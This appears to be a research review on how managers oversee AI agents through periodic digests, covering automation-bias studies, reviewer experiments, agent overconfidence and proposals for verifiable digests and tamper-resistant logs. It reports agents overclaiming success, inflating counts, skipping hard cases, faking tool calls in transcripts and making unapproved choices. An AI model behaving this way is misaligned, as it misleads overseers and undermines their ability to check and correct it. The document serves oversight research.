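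In all this research, people encountered failures while using the system. Digests remove many of those failures but keep the successes. Suppose, for illustration, that each success adds one point to a person's trust and each failure takes away 20. In world A, someone who watched all 200 refunds and could recognise the wrong ones would count 180 successes and 20 failures, for a net loss of 220 points. The manager, who reads the digest as 196 successes and four failures, would gain 116. Although both are equally sensitive to failure, the watcher would become suspicious of the agent while the manager would trust it more every week.

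If reading about an error reduces trust less than seeing it happen, the manager's trust would grow even more. When they learn of a serious failure outside the summaries, perhaps from a furious customer, it may be the first they have experienced directly. They could then go from trusting the agent too much to taking all refunds away from it, including the kinds it handles well.

### Being told an accuracy figure

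The experiments by Yin and colleagues are the closest of the older ones to digest reading, because participants learned a system's accuracy from a summary. The researchers asked 1,994 people online to predict whether people on 40 speed dates wanted to see their date again. Each participant made a prediction, saw a machine learning model's prediction, and could then change their answer.

At the start, some people read that the model had scored 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% in earlier tests, and others got no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions from the model. Halfway through, a screen showed people their own accuracy on the first 20 dates and the model's, which was always 80%.

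The researchers call the 80% "observed accuracy", but participants never learned whether any particular prediction was right. They read a percentage covering a batch of recent work, much as the refund manager does on Monday, though they also saw every case and every prediction, which the manager doesn't.

Yin and colleagues measured how often people who disagreed with the model switched to its answer. The accuracy figure from earlier tests accounted for 6.1% of the variation in switching between participants before the screen appeared, and 1.4% afterwards. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference, but the stakes were too small to conclude much about someone whose job is at risk.

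People also distinguished only coarsely between the figures. Those who saw 60% or 70% behaved much like those who saw no figure, and those who saw 90% behaved much like those who saw 95%. Yet a model that is 90% accurate makes twice as many errors as one that is 95% accurate. Lee and See would call this poor resolution. If a refund agent's accuracy fell from 95% to 90%, a manager might read the new figure correctly but supervise the agent no differently.

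A second experiment, with 757 people, varied the score shown on the screen. When the score was 100%, people still followed a model more if its stated accuracy was 90% rather than 60%. When the score was 55%, the stated accuracy made no detectable difference. But a third experiment, with 1,042 people, widened the gap between the stated accuracies to 50% and 90%, and the higher figure led people to follow the model more even after a score of 55%. So a vendor's impressive test result can still have some influence after a week of poor performance.

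The third experiment also showed directly that people followed the model more when its recent score was higher, whichever accuracy figure they had read at the start. They gave that score a lot of weight for one that covered only 20 predictions. The stated accuracies in the first experiment came from tests on 500 speed daters, though participants knew only that the data set was large. Combining 90% accuracy on 500 cases with 80% on 20 gives 89.6%, so the recent score should barely have affected anyone who thought the two sets of cases were alike. Participants may have had good reason to doubt that, since a model often does worse in use than in testing.

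The refund manager would probably also give a recent figure in the digest more weight than the vendor's test results. This is sensible if the figure is right, as it always was in these experiments. But in world A, the digest implies 98% accuracy when the true figure is 90%, and the manager would base their trust on the 98%.

Yin and colleagues also examined why people changed their minds after seeing the screen. The data best fitted the idea that people trusted the model more if it had done better than they had, except when it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. A manager who used to handle refunds personally can roughly compare the agent's performance with their own, but someone who took over the agent without ever having done the work can't.

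### Warnings and first-hand experience

Reading a digest can teach a manager that the agent sometimes makes mistakes, but it can't give them the experience of finding one. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared being warned about failures with experiencing them. They had 24 people operate a simulated industrial process with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced the system missing faults, while the others were only told that failures might occur.

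Experiencing a failure made people more careful only about that kind of failure. People who had experienced misses were less complacent about the alarms and overlooked fewer faults when no alarm sounded. But they were as complacent about the system's diagnoses as people who had only received the warning, and they followed wrong diagnoses just as often.

The result is also less vulnerable to Moray and Inagaki's objection, because the researchers assessed complacency separately from the errors it led to. But the participants were few and watched a live system, so the study shows that experience can work better than a warning, but not how much better it would work for someone reading periodic summaries.

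People who read the odds of a gamble tend to give rare outcomes more weight than people who learn the odds by playing, many of whom never come across the rare outcome. This might seem to predict the opposite result, but those readers see an exact probability each time they choose, whereas a general warning that "failures might occur" contains no number and is easy to forget. A manager who reads "about 8% of the refunds not listed as errors are wrong" might respond more strongly, although this experiment didn't test such a statement.

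### What has reduced the bias

Skitka's second experiment tested several simple remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. They used the same flight simulation, and the aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The table also includes the result from Bahner and colleagues.

| Remedy | Effect on missed events | Effect on following wrong output |
|---|---|---|
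| Telling people they must verify every instruction | None detected | None detected (3.31 of 6 followed, against 3.84 with ordinary training) |
| Showing the word "Verify" with every instruction | None detected | None detected |
| Adding a second person to help monitor | None detected | None detected |
| Teaching people about both kinds of error and how to avoid them | None detected | Fell by a third, to 2.59 of 6 |
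| Letting people experience misses in training | Fell | None detected |

Teaching people about the errors worked better than ordering them to check. A short explanation reduced the share of wrong instructions that students followed by a third, which makes it worth giving. But those students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, which is fair if "prevent" means eliminate.

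All of these people were monitoring live. For someone who reads digests, a missed event is roughly like an error the digest leaves out, and a wrong instruction is roughly like a false statement in it. A lesson on automation bias might therefore make the manager more sceptical of a claim like "all refunds correct", but the evidence gives little reason to expect it to make them look for errors the digest doesn't mention.

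First-hand experience is more promising for errors that the digests omit. Before taking over the agent, the manager could read some old digests and then open the cases behind them, including several wrong refunds that went unreported. Bahner's result suggests choosing a variety of cases. A manager who has only seen the agent overlook a duplicate request may not think to question its reading of the returns policy.

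Adding a second crew member did not help in Skitka's study, which matters because companies often respond to a risk by having another person sign off. Both people in each pair could see the gauges and were responsible for monitoring them, though the second also had arithmetic problems to do. Two managers reading the same digest have less information than those pairs did, and each may assume that the other has opened some of the cases.

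Accountability has worked better. In another experiment, people showed less automation bias when they were answerable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The refund manager is already answerable for the refunds in principle, but if their employer only asks how quickly customers get their money, they have little reason to spend time opening cases that the digest lists as correct.

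## Experiments on people reviewing what AI agents have done

In 2026, several research groups asked people to review AI agents' work and recorded which errors they caught. Most participants could open the work itself, and many could have redone it. The refund manager sees only a digest, so they would probably catch fewer errors. But they are responsible for the refunds, so they may also try harder than a volunteer in a one-hour session.

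### Better summaries, the same errors missed

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, Microsoft software for supervising an agent that works in a web browser. It shows the agent's plan, a text description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

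In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

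Ordering a pizza went better, with one failure in nine attempts. In that attempt, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The participant believed the agent's log, which recorded three items in the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two. Looking at the cart would have exposed the error, but a supervisor who reads "three items ordered" in a weekly digest can't do that.

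Participants found the full record long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter designs. The flowchart showed the agent's main steps. The citation design was a short written justification of the answer, with links to screenshots. The specification was a checklist of requirements for a correct answer, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. Participants saw a finished task and judged whether the answer was right.

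| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time | Average preference rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes | 2.75 |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes | 2.17 |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes | 2.08 |

Participants ranked the original display last by overall preference, with an average rank of 3.00. But the eight who also ranked the designs by how well they supported checking put it first on average, because of its detail.

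Each design had its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference between designs. Still, the participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's steps looked reasonable, but an agent can follow reasonable steps and still copy the wrong price from the right page. A summary such as "Checked the order, applied the policy, issued the refund" would also describe both a correct refund and a wrong one.

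For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the specification and linked each checklist item to the relevant part of the record. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary display, and half of the answers were wrong. The researchers reported differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation and corrects for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

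| Measure | Ordinary display | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy was slightly lower with the ordinary display only because they also rejected two right answers when using it. The new display didn't help them catch more errors, but it seems to have made them more confident about the errors they missed. The effect on confidence and the gain in speed are both uncertain, since one interval barely excludes zero and the other includes it.

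The checklist may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. A digest compiled from an agent's self-reports would have the same flaw. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have made the results of the two displays more similar.

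### Confident and wrong

A silent defect is an error that triggers no visible warning and passes routine checks. For the refund manager, any wrong refund that the digest lists as handled is a silent defect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find such defects in code. They had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a silent defect, and one that visibly failed the automated checks.

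Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, and question the agent. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants still resolved only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects that had a usable outcome.

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their final program met every requirement. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they missed the defect. Their confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they resolved it. In the first round it averaged 4.1 for missed defects and 4.3 for resolved ones, and in the second round 3.9 and 4.2.

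Most participants who missed a defect had done some checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. In 23 cases, these extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases, participants tested something specific to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 cases and fixed the defect in 26. Participants resolved two other defects without a targeted test.

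One task was to calculate the balance on a member's account, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. A reviewer has to suspect a particular fault to think of that test, whereas they can ask the agent "are you sure?" or reread its summary without suspecting one.

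The confidence ratings were about single programs rather than how often the agent was right, so they don't directly measure a supervisor's calibration. But a supervisor who misses errors while feeling sure will also misjudge how often the agent is right. Suppose the refund manager opens 50 random refunds in world A, where 10% are wrong. If they catch 39% of the errors, they will find about two of the five and conclude that the error rate is 4%.

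Time spent and self-rated thoroughness both distinguished resolved defects from missed ones better than confidence did. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it. The 16 people who resolved one defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on average, on the task where they succeeded. These ratings were informative only relative to a person's usual rating, because people who generally rated themselves higher weren't reliably more thorough than others.

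Programmers who knew the language better also resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the same holds for refunds, a manager who used to process them would be a better reviewer than one who has only used agents for years.

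### After a failure, and after feedback

Before the main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its output without much thought. Several had realised they were doing this only when something went wrong. One had found that an article cited by an AI didn't exist, and said this "snapped me out of it".

That alertness may fade quickly. Participants in the experiment resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference was statistically significant, even after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but only six people contributed to the second figure, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Overall, participants resolved about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

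If the effect is real, a digest that reports a serious error might make the refund manager look closely at the next few refunds, but a clean digest the following Monday might be enough to end that scrutiny. The interval in the experiment was a single short task, though, and nobody knows how alertness fades over a week in which the manager does other work.

Feedback seems to have had a more lasting effect. Between the two rounds, participants saw how their first three programs had done in a fuller set of tests. They resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. They didn't check more often, but more of their checks produced the evidence they needed, and they interpreted it correctly more often. One participant, who had thought all three programs were fine, checked more thoroughly after learning that one had failed.

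Everyone received feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Their confidence barely changed, averaging 4.17 on silent-defect tasks in the first round and 4.09 in the second. Their performance moved closer to their confidence, but a high confidence rating was still a poor indicator that a particular program was correct.

In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, people adjusted how much they followed a model after seeing its recent score. Dissanayake's participants saw their own results, including errors they had missed. A digest doesn't contain this information. The refund manager could get similar feedback only if somebody first established which refunds were wrong.

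### When there is no error to find

A count of errors doesn't cover everything an agent does, because some of it is a matter of judgement. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which changed the price. Only two participants noticed the assumption, and whether it was an error depended on where the person lived. In another task, one participant saw that the agent had found only five of six relevant recipes and decided that five was "probably good enough".

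*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested who makes such decisions when experts work with an agent. The trial, run at Anthropic, involved 50 practitioners of causal inference, which means using data to estimate what effect something had. They used the company's coding agent to evaluate an advisory programme run by a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand the programme or end it.

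Participants had to make four decisions in the analysis, each with two defensible options, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option, and participants didn't know it had been assigned a side.

Participants chose the option the agent favored 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They chose a given option about 86% of the time when the agent favored it and about 14% of the time when the agent favored the other, an effect of 72 percentage points.

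Participants often had no view of their own to give up. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent stated its preference first in 77% of decisions. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But even participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

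Participants' explanations afterwards gave little sign of this. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI won't fully reveal its influence. Similarly, an employer wouldn't learn the full extent of an agent's influence by asking the refund manager whether they think for themselves.

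The evidence about the final recommendation is weaker. The side the agent took on that question changed the share of participants who chose that side by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, the sides the agent took on the earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. So the agent may have influenced the final recommendation mainly through the earlier decisions.

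When an analyst defers to the agent on a judgement call, such as how to measure yield, a second reviewer looking for mistakes will find none, because neither the agent's choice nor the alternative is wrong. This differs from overlooking a silent defect, which a better test would have revealed. An estimate of the agent's accuracy doesn't help either, because accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and a judgement call has no single right answer. Supervisors need to know which way the agent tends to decide and whether they would have decided the same way.

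Suppose the shop's policy lets staff settle a late return with either cash or store credit, and the agent chooses credit in 28 of the week's 30 cases. The digest correctly reports no errors. The manager could know the agent's error rate exactly and still not realise that the agent has, in practice, decided how the shop treats late returns.

Such leanings probably won't cancel out. In the trial, coin flips set the agents' preferences, so they varied between participants, but an agent with no assigned side tends to be consistent. KIberblick reports that such an agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. A company that uses one agent for every late return would get the same preference thousands of times.

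Some of the deference in the trial may have been harmless. If two options are equally good, following a colleague's suggestion saves time, and KIberblick notes that the first proposal in an ordinary meeting influences the discussion in a similar way. The researchers had also told the agent to argue for one side, which may have made it more persuasive than usual. The trial used one task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but not farming. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 people had started.

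Participants in the trial could at least ask for arguments against the agent's choice. The refund manager reads the digest after the agent has issued the store credit, and the digest may not mention that cash was an option.

### Reviewing at the end or along the way

If people review finished work badly, they might do better by checking each step as the agent takes it. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, tested both approaches with 16 people, most of them graduate students. Each person did one spreadsheet task with PISTA, an agent that pauses whenever it changes data or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each pause, it explains the step, shows the formula, and lets the user edit just that step. Each person did another task with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

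| Measure | Review at each step | Review at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task's requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Problems found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Points covered when explaining what the agent did | 4.38 | 2.94 |

Only the last difference was clearly larger than chance would produce. People who reviewed each step could explain the agent's work better and felt more in control. But the tasks came out about equally well, and the count of problems includes some that the software pointed out.

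Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires taking part in decisions as the agent makes them, rather than better review afterwards. Their interviews partly support this, since several participants described problems they thought they would otherwise have missed. The task results don't support it yet. One participant also said they felt less need to check thoroughly because they trusted the step-by-step agent more. About half of the requirements went unmet under either approach, so that extra trust wasn't justified.

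Other experiments support the narrower conclusion that people understand work better when they take part in it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared an agent that wrote code for its users with a chatbot whose users wrote the code themselves. People who used the agent completed the first task more accurately but understood the code less well, and they did no better than the chatbot users when they had to extend it. They still preferred the agent. Among the agent's users, novices submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less, so the quality of the code was a poor guide to whether a person could supervise further work.

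*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) observed 20 professionals doing a data-science hiring test with an agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often divided the task and examined the agent's output, even though this meant finishing less. The participants chose how much to delegate, so differences in skill or trust may partly explain the results.

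Better understanding would help the refund manager judge which kinds of refund are likely to go wrong. But reviewing 200 refunds step by step would defeat most of the purpose of having an agent, and a manager who did it every week would probably start approving steps automatically, as most users of coding agents seem to. None of these experiments tested an occasional step-by-step review by someone who otherwise reads only digests.

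### From one session to months of digests

The review experiments are small, and each participant took part in only one session. The smallest, *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026), observed four software engineers, one at each of four experience levels, as they worked with a coding agent. A study this small can suggest behaviors to look for but can't show how common they are.

Errors were also far more frequent than a manager would normally see. Half of the answers in the last Magentic-UI study were wrong, as were two thirds of the programs in Dissanayake's study, so participants were regularly reminded that the agent could fail. In the earlier research on automation, people monitored less well as systems became more reliable, so a manager whose agent gets 2% of refunds wrong may catch a smaller share of the errors than these participants did. On the other hand, the low stakes could have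 made participants check less than a manager would. One of Dissanayake's participants said they would have checked more if the tasks had seemed important.

Magentic-UI also ran on older models, OpenAI's GPT-4o in the second study and GPT-5 in the third, and Dissanayake and colleagues planted their defects. Current agents would get many of these tasks right, so reviewers would encounter errors less often. That wouldn't necessarily change how well reviewers spot errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to see.

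No published study seems to have followed supervisors through weeks of digests and compared their estimates of an agent's accuracy with the actual figure. Each summary in these experiments described one task, so even the people who reviewed at the end had far more detail about each case than the refund manager gets.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times about their own use of AI. It suggests that, on complex technical tasks, they may have moved towards trusting AI beyond what they could verify. But these people used AI themselves and didn't supervise an agent through reports.

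*Learning to Trust* (2026) measured the right thing over a shorter period. Participants judged repeatedly whether an AI was correct, and the AI attached a level of confidence to each answer. The researchers grouped the answers by that confidence and used a measure called expected calibration error:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between actual and perceived accuracy)

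Participants' estimates improved substantially over the trials, even when the AI was more confident about the answers it was more likely to get wrong. They could have learned to treat high confidence as a sign of error only by finding out when the AI was right. The result is therefore encouraging only for supervisors who get such feedback, which digests seldom provide.

The same measure would suit a study of digest readers, with tasks grouped by kind. The accounts manager's overall estimate was almost exactly right, but it was 4 percentage points too low for the routine nine tenths of invoices and 35 too high for the rest, so the calibration error is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 35 = 7.1 percentage points. A researcher could ask supervisors for an estimate for each kind of task every week, and independently check which cases the agent got wrong. Some supervisors could receive digests that disclose most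 errors and others digests that disclose few, to test whether readers ever notice the difference.

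## What a digest must contain and how its claims are checked

Without such a study, whoever designs a digest has to work from separate evidence about what agents' reports leave out and how people read them. Suppose the refund manager's Monday digest reads, in full:

> The agent handled 200 refund requests this week. It found and corrected 4 errors and resolved a few minor payment issues. All other refunds followed company policy. Average handling time fell to six minutes. The agent is 95% confident in these results.

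"Handled" could mean that the agent paid the refund or only that it opened the request. "Corrected" could mean that the shop has its money back or that the agent has sent an email asking for it. The claim about company policy has no stated basis, and the 95% could refer to each refund or to the whole week. The handling time is clear, but it does not measure accuracy.

A better digest of the same week would start with counts:

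| Kind of request | Received | Finished | Waiting for customer | Skipped | Finished after opening the policy page | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unopened item | 120 | 118 | 2 | 0 | 118 | 1 |
| Opened packaging | 40 | 38 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Late return | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Damaged item | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| All | 200 | 190 | 6 | 4 | 161 | 4 |

The rest would fit in a second table, with the source of each line:

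| Item | This week | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Known errors | Duplicate payment of $140, caught by the payment software (reversal requested, money not yet back). Overpayments of $65 and $20, noticed by the agent (both recovered). Underpayment of $12, reported by the customer (now paid). | Action log, complaints |
| Payments | The payment provider confirms 187 of 190. Three are pending. | Provider's records |
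| Spot checks | 10 refunds: 9 right, 1 wrong (a $15 fee on an opened box). Past eight weeks: 8 of 80 wrong (10%, 95% interval 4% to 19%). | A colleague |
| Not checked by anyone | Whether the other 180 refunds followed policy | Action log |
| Decisions you haven't approved | Store credit for 28 of 30 late returns, where policy also allowed cash. Boxes with a broken seal treated as opened, which the policy doesn't cover (6 cases). | Language model, with links to cases |
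| Departures from instructions | 2 damaged items refunded without asking for a photo | Action log |
| Changes | New model since Wednesday, which finished 84 of the 190. Damaged items up from 3 to 10. No new tools. | Vendor, action log |
| Stated confidence | 95% or higher for 172 refunds. Of 70 earlier refunds with that rating that a person checked, 64 were right (91%). | Action log, spot checks |

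This digest takes a few minutes to read and gives the manager a task for Monday. The manager should check more refunds on opened packaging, because the agent rarely opened the policy for them and this week's spot check found a wrong one.

### Why each item belongs there

The agent finished 95% of all requests but only four of the ten requests involving damaged items. A digest that counted only finished work would hide this difference, and an agent could look more accurate by skipping the cases it was likely to get wrong.

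Software should compute these counts from the action log, because agents' own counts can be unreliable. Some reports that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand gave figures such as 39 modified files or 62 new tests, but the log contained a few edits and a commit, with nothing to confirm the number.

The policy column shows what the agent examined and what it didn't. The agent may have correctly remembered the rule on opened packaging from an earlier case, but if it misremembered, the same mistake affects up to 29 refunds. The agents in OverclaimBench seldom admitted such gaps, so the software has to identify them from the log. But opening a page doesn't prove that the agent applied it correctly.

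The digest needs to give the amount, kind and source of each error. The duplicate payment accounts for $140 of the week's $237 in known errors. Listing the source reminds the supervisor that some kinds of error, such as overpayments, are less likely to come to light.

A digest should list each action that is hard to undo, if there are few enough of them. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 0.3% of actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. In refund work, nearly all actions are payments, so the manager would have to set a threshold, such as $500, above which refunds are listed individually.

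A digest should show each outcome claim beside the action that verified it, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking claims with no such action in the log. "All other refunds followed company policy" is one of these, so the better digest replaces it with the number of refunds nobody has checked.

The action also has to verify that particular claim. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output down to a line listing 236 files checked and no fixes applied. That line showed only that the checker had run, and a later check found a formatting error. Another agent reported that a website's new version was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had tested the old one. A reader who saw the checker's line or the version number next to the claim could have caught the mistake.

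Yang and colleagues recommend stating, with each claim, what it applies to, the conditions of the test, the supporting record and anything still unverified. They rewrite the report of the agent that had tested its plugin only against a simulation of the program OpenCode. Their version gives the result of that test and adds, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked".

A check can also look right without verifying what it was meant to. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reported passing all four checks of a connection to an outside service. The software had reused a stored response, so the checks passed without contacting the service.

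Each decision the agent made without the supervisor's approval needs its own line in the digest, because an error count leaves it out. The line should give the agent's choice, the alternative and the number of cases. If the agent has been giving store credit for late returns, for example, the digest can drop that line once the supervisor has approved the practice or ruled it out.

In another case from Sun and colleagues, an agent had to choose a setting for a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. Nobody had told it whether overall accuracy mattered more than recall, the share of relevant items the classifier finds. The agent assumed accuracy did and chose a setting with 80% accuracy and 33% recall over one with 70% accuracy and 100% recall. It explained this assumption only when it delivered the result. When given a tool that prompted it to review its choices, the agent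 asked the user first. The user also preferred accuracy, so the choice was the same, but this time the user made it. A digest arrives after the fact, so the agent should put consequential choices to the manager before Monday's digest.

The digest should list only departures from what the supervisor asked for or approved, because agents depart from their plans so often that a full list would be useless. In the Kraishan study, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps, and the extent of their departures didn't predict whether the developer later changed the code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35).

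A change that looks like a technicality can make a comparison unfair. In a study by Sun and colleagues, an agent compared a new search method with an existing one. After a system error, it switched to a backup way of running the test that generated random numbers differently, so the two methods were no longer tested under the same conditions. Its report mentioned the backup but not this consequence.

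A digest needs a line on any change in the model, tools or mix of tasks, because such changes make older results a poorer guide to current performance. In the example, nearly all of the eight-week spot-check record covers the previous model's work.

Only the spot checks in the digest estimate how often the agent is right, rather than how often somebody noticed it was wrong. The digest must report their sample size, because one wrong refund in a sample of ten is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. Because that range is so wide, the digest also gives the eight-week total.

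### How sure the agent says it is

An agent's stated confidence is a prediction, not a measurement, and recent studies found it far too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 coding tasks, then had the same model review the finished work and estimate the chance it was correct. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents state their confidence at every step while answering hard research questions. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked for an estimate before the agent started command-line tasks.

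| Study | Model | When it gave the estimate | Overestimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2 Codex | After | 38 (73% predicted, 35% actual) |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | After | 55 (77% predicted, 22% actual) |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | After | 34 (61% predicted, 27% actual) |
| Li and colleagues | Five open-weight models | At the last step | 34 (65% predicted, 31% actual) |
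| Suvarna and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | Before | 13 to 15 |
| Suvarna and colleagues | Two small models | Before | 22 to 41 |

Most of these models have newer successors, whose gaps may differ, but there is little reason to assume the problem goes away as models improve. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, and that newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that letting agents reason for longer had almost no effect on their overconfidence, while giving them more information about the task reduced it.

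Models that state the same confidence can also have very different success rates. On one task in the study by Suvarna and colleagues, two models both predicted an 88% chance of success, but one solved the task in 26 of 32 attempts and the other in none.

The digest should show the agent's stated confidence beside how often it has been right at that confidence level. In the example, the agent was right in 64 of the 70 checked refunds that it had rated at 95% or higher. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 82% to 97%. A person has to judge whether the agent was right, because if the agent checked its own work, every error it missed would count as correct. The count also has to restart when the model changes.

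A supervisor can use a hit rate to correct for an agent's average confidence, but not to tell good work from bad. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates to fit its actual results, which left a calibration error of only 0.01. But the original estimates had an AUROC of 0.58. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The rescaled estimates would mostly be close to the 35% average, so they would be accurate overall but wouldn't help a supervisor decide which work to open.

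Stated confidence can serve that purpose even when it's much too high. Li and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.85 for confidence at the last step, though none of their measures exceeded 0.60 halfway through the task. When they treated any final confidence below 90% as a predicted failure, they caught 76% of failures, and 88% of the runs they flagged had failed.

Of those runs, 62% were failures, so a smaller share of flags would be correct for refunds, where errors are rarer. Judging from the figures, the rule also flagged about 17% of successful runs. If it worked equally well in world A, where 20 of 200 refunds are wrong, the manager would open about 45 refunds and find 15 of the 20 errors. Opening 45 at random would find four or five.

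The refund agent may not do so well. Kaddour and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58 for reviews of finished code, while Li and colleagues found 0.79 to 0.87 for command-line tasks, so the type of work alone may not explain the difference. It may be that an agent doing the work has some idea of where it struggled, while a reviewer sees only a plausible result. The manager should use checked cases to find out whether low-confidence refunds are wrong more often. In the example, a person has checked only ten refunds rated below 95% and found eight of them right, but ten cases are too few to tell.

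Training can improve these estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) rewarded a small model for predicting whether it would complete household tasks in a text-based game, and the model's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and was worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. A refund agent trained this way might learn that damaged items are difficult, which the manager could also see from a table of errors by kind.

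### Who should write which part

The counts should come from the action log without a language model in between. A model can write the parts that need interpretation, such as the line about broken seals, if it links each statement to the cases behind it. Someone other than the agent should do the spot checks. A second copy of the same model isn't independent enough because it might misread the same rules.

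This division of labour works only if the agent can't edit the log. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents use a simple log file, which malicious add-ons can overwrite. It recommends letting only the software that runs the agent write to the log, and using storage that accepts new entries but no changes to existing ones, or that at least reveals tampering. The agent itself can also falsify the record, as OpenAI's agents did when they faked tool calls in their transcripts.

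*Assay* (2026) describes one way to do this for software projects. The program that carries out the agent's commands signs each entry in a record of claims and evidence, using a secret key that the agent never sees. If anyone changes an entry without the key, its signature no longer matches. A correction is added as a new entry that refers to the old one. If the refund agent settled a case on Tuesday and reopened it on Thursday, both entries would remain, and the digest software could count the case once.

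*Assay* also lists claims whose evidence is out of date because the code has changed. A refund digest could similarly list decisions the manager approved under an older version of the returns policy.

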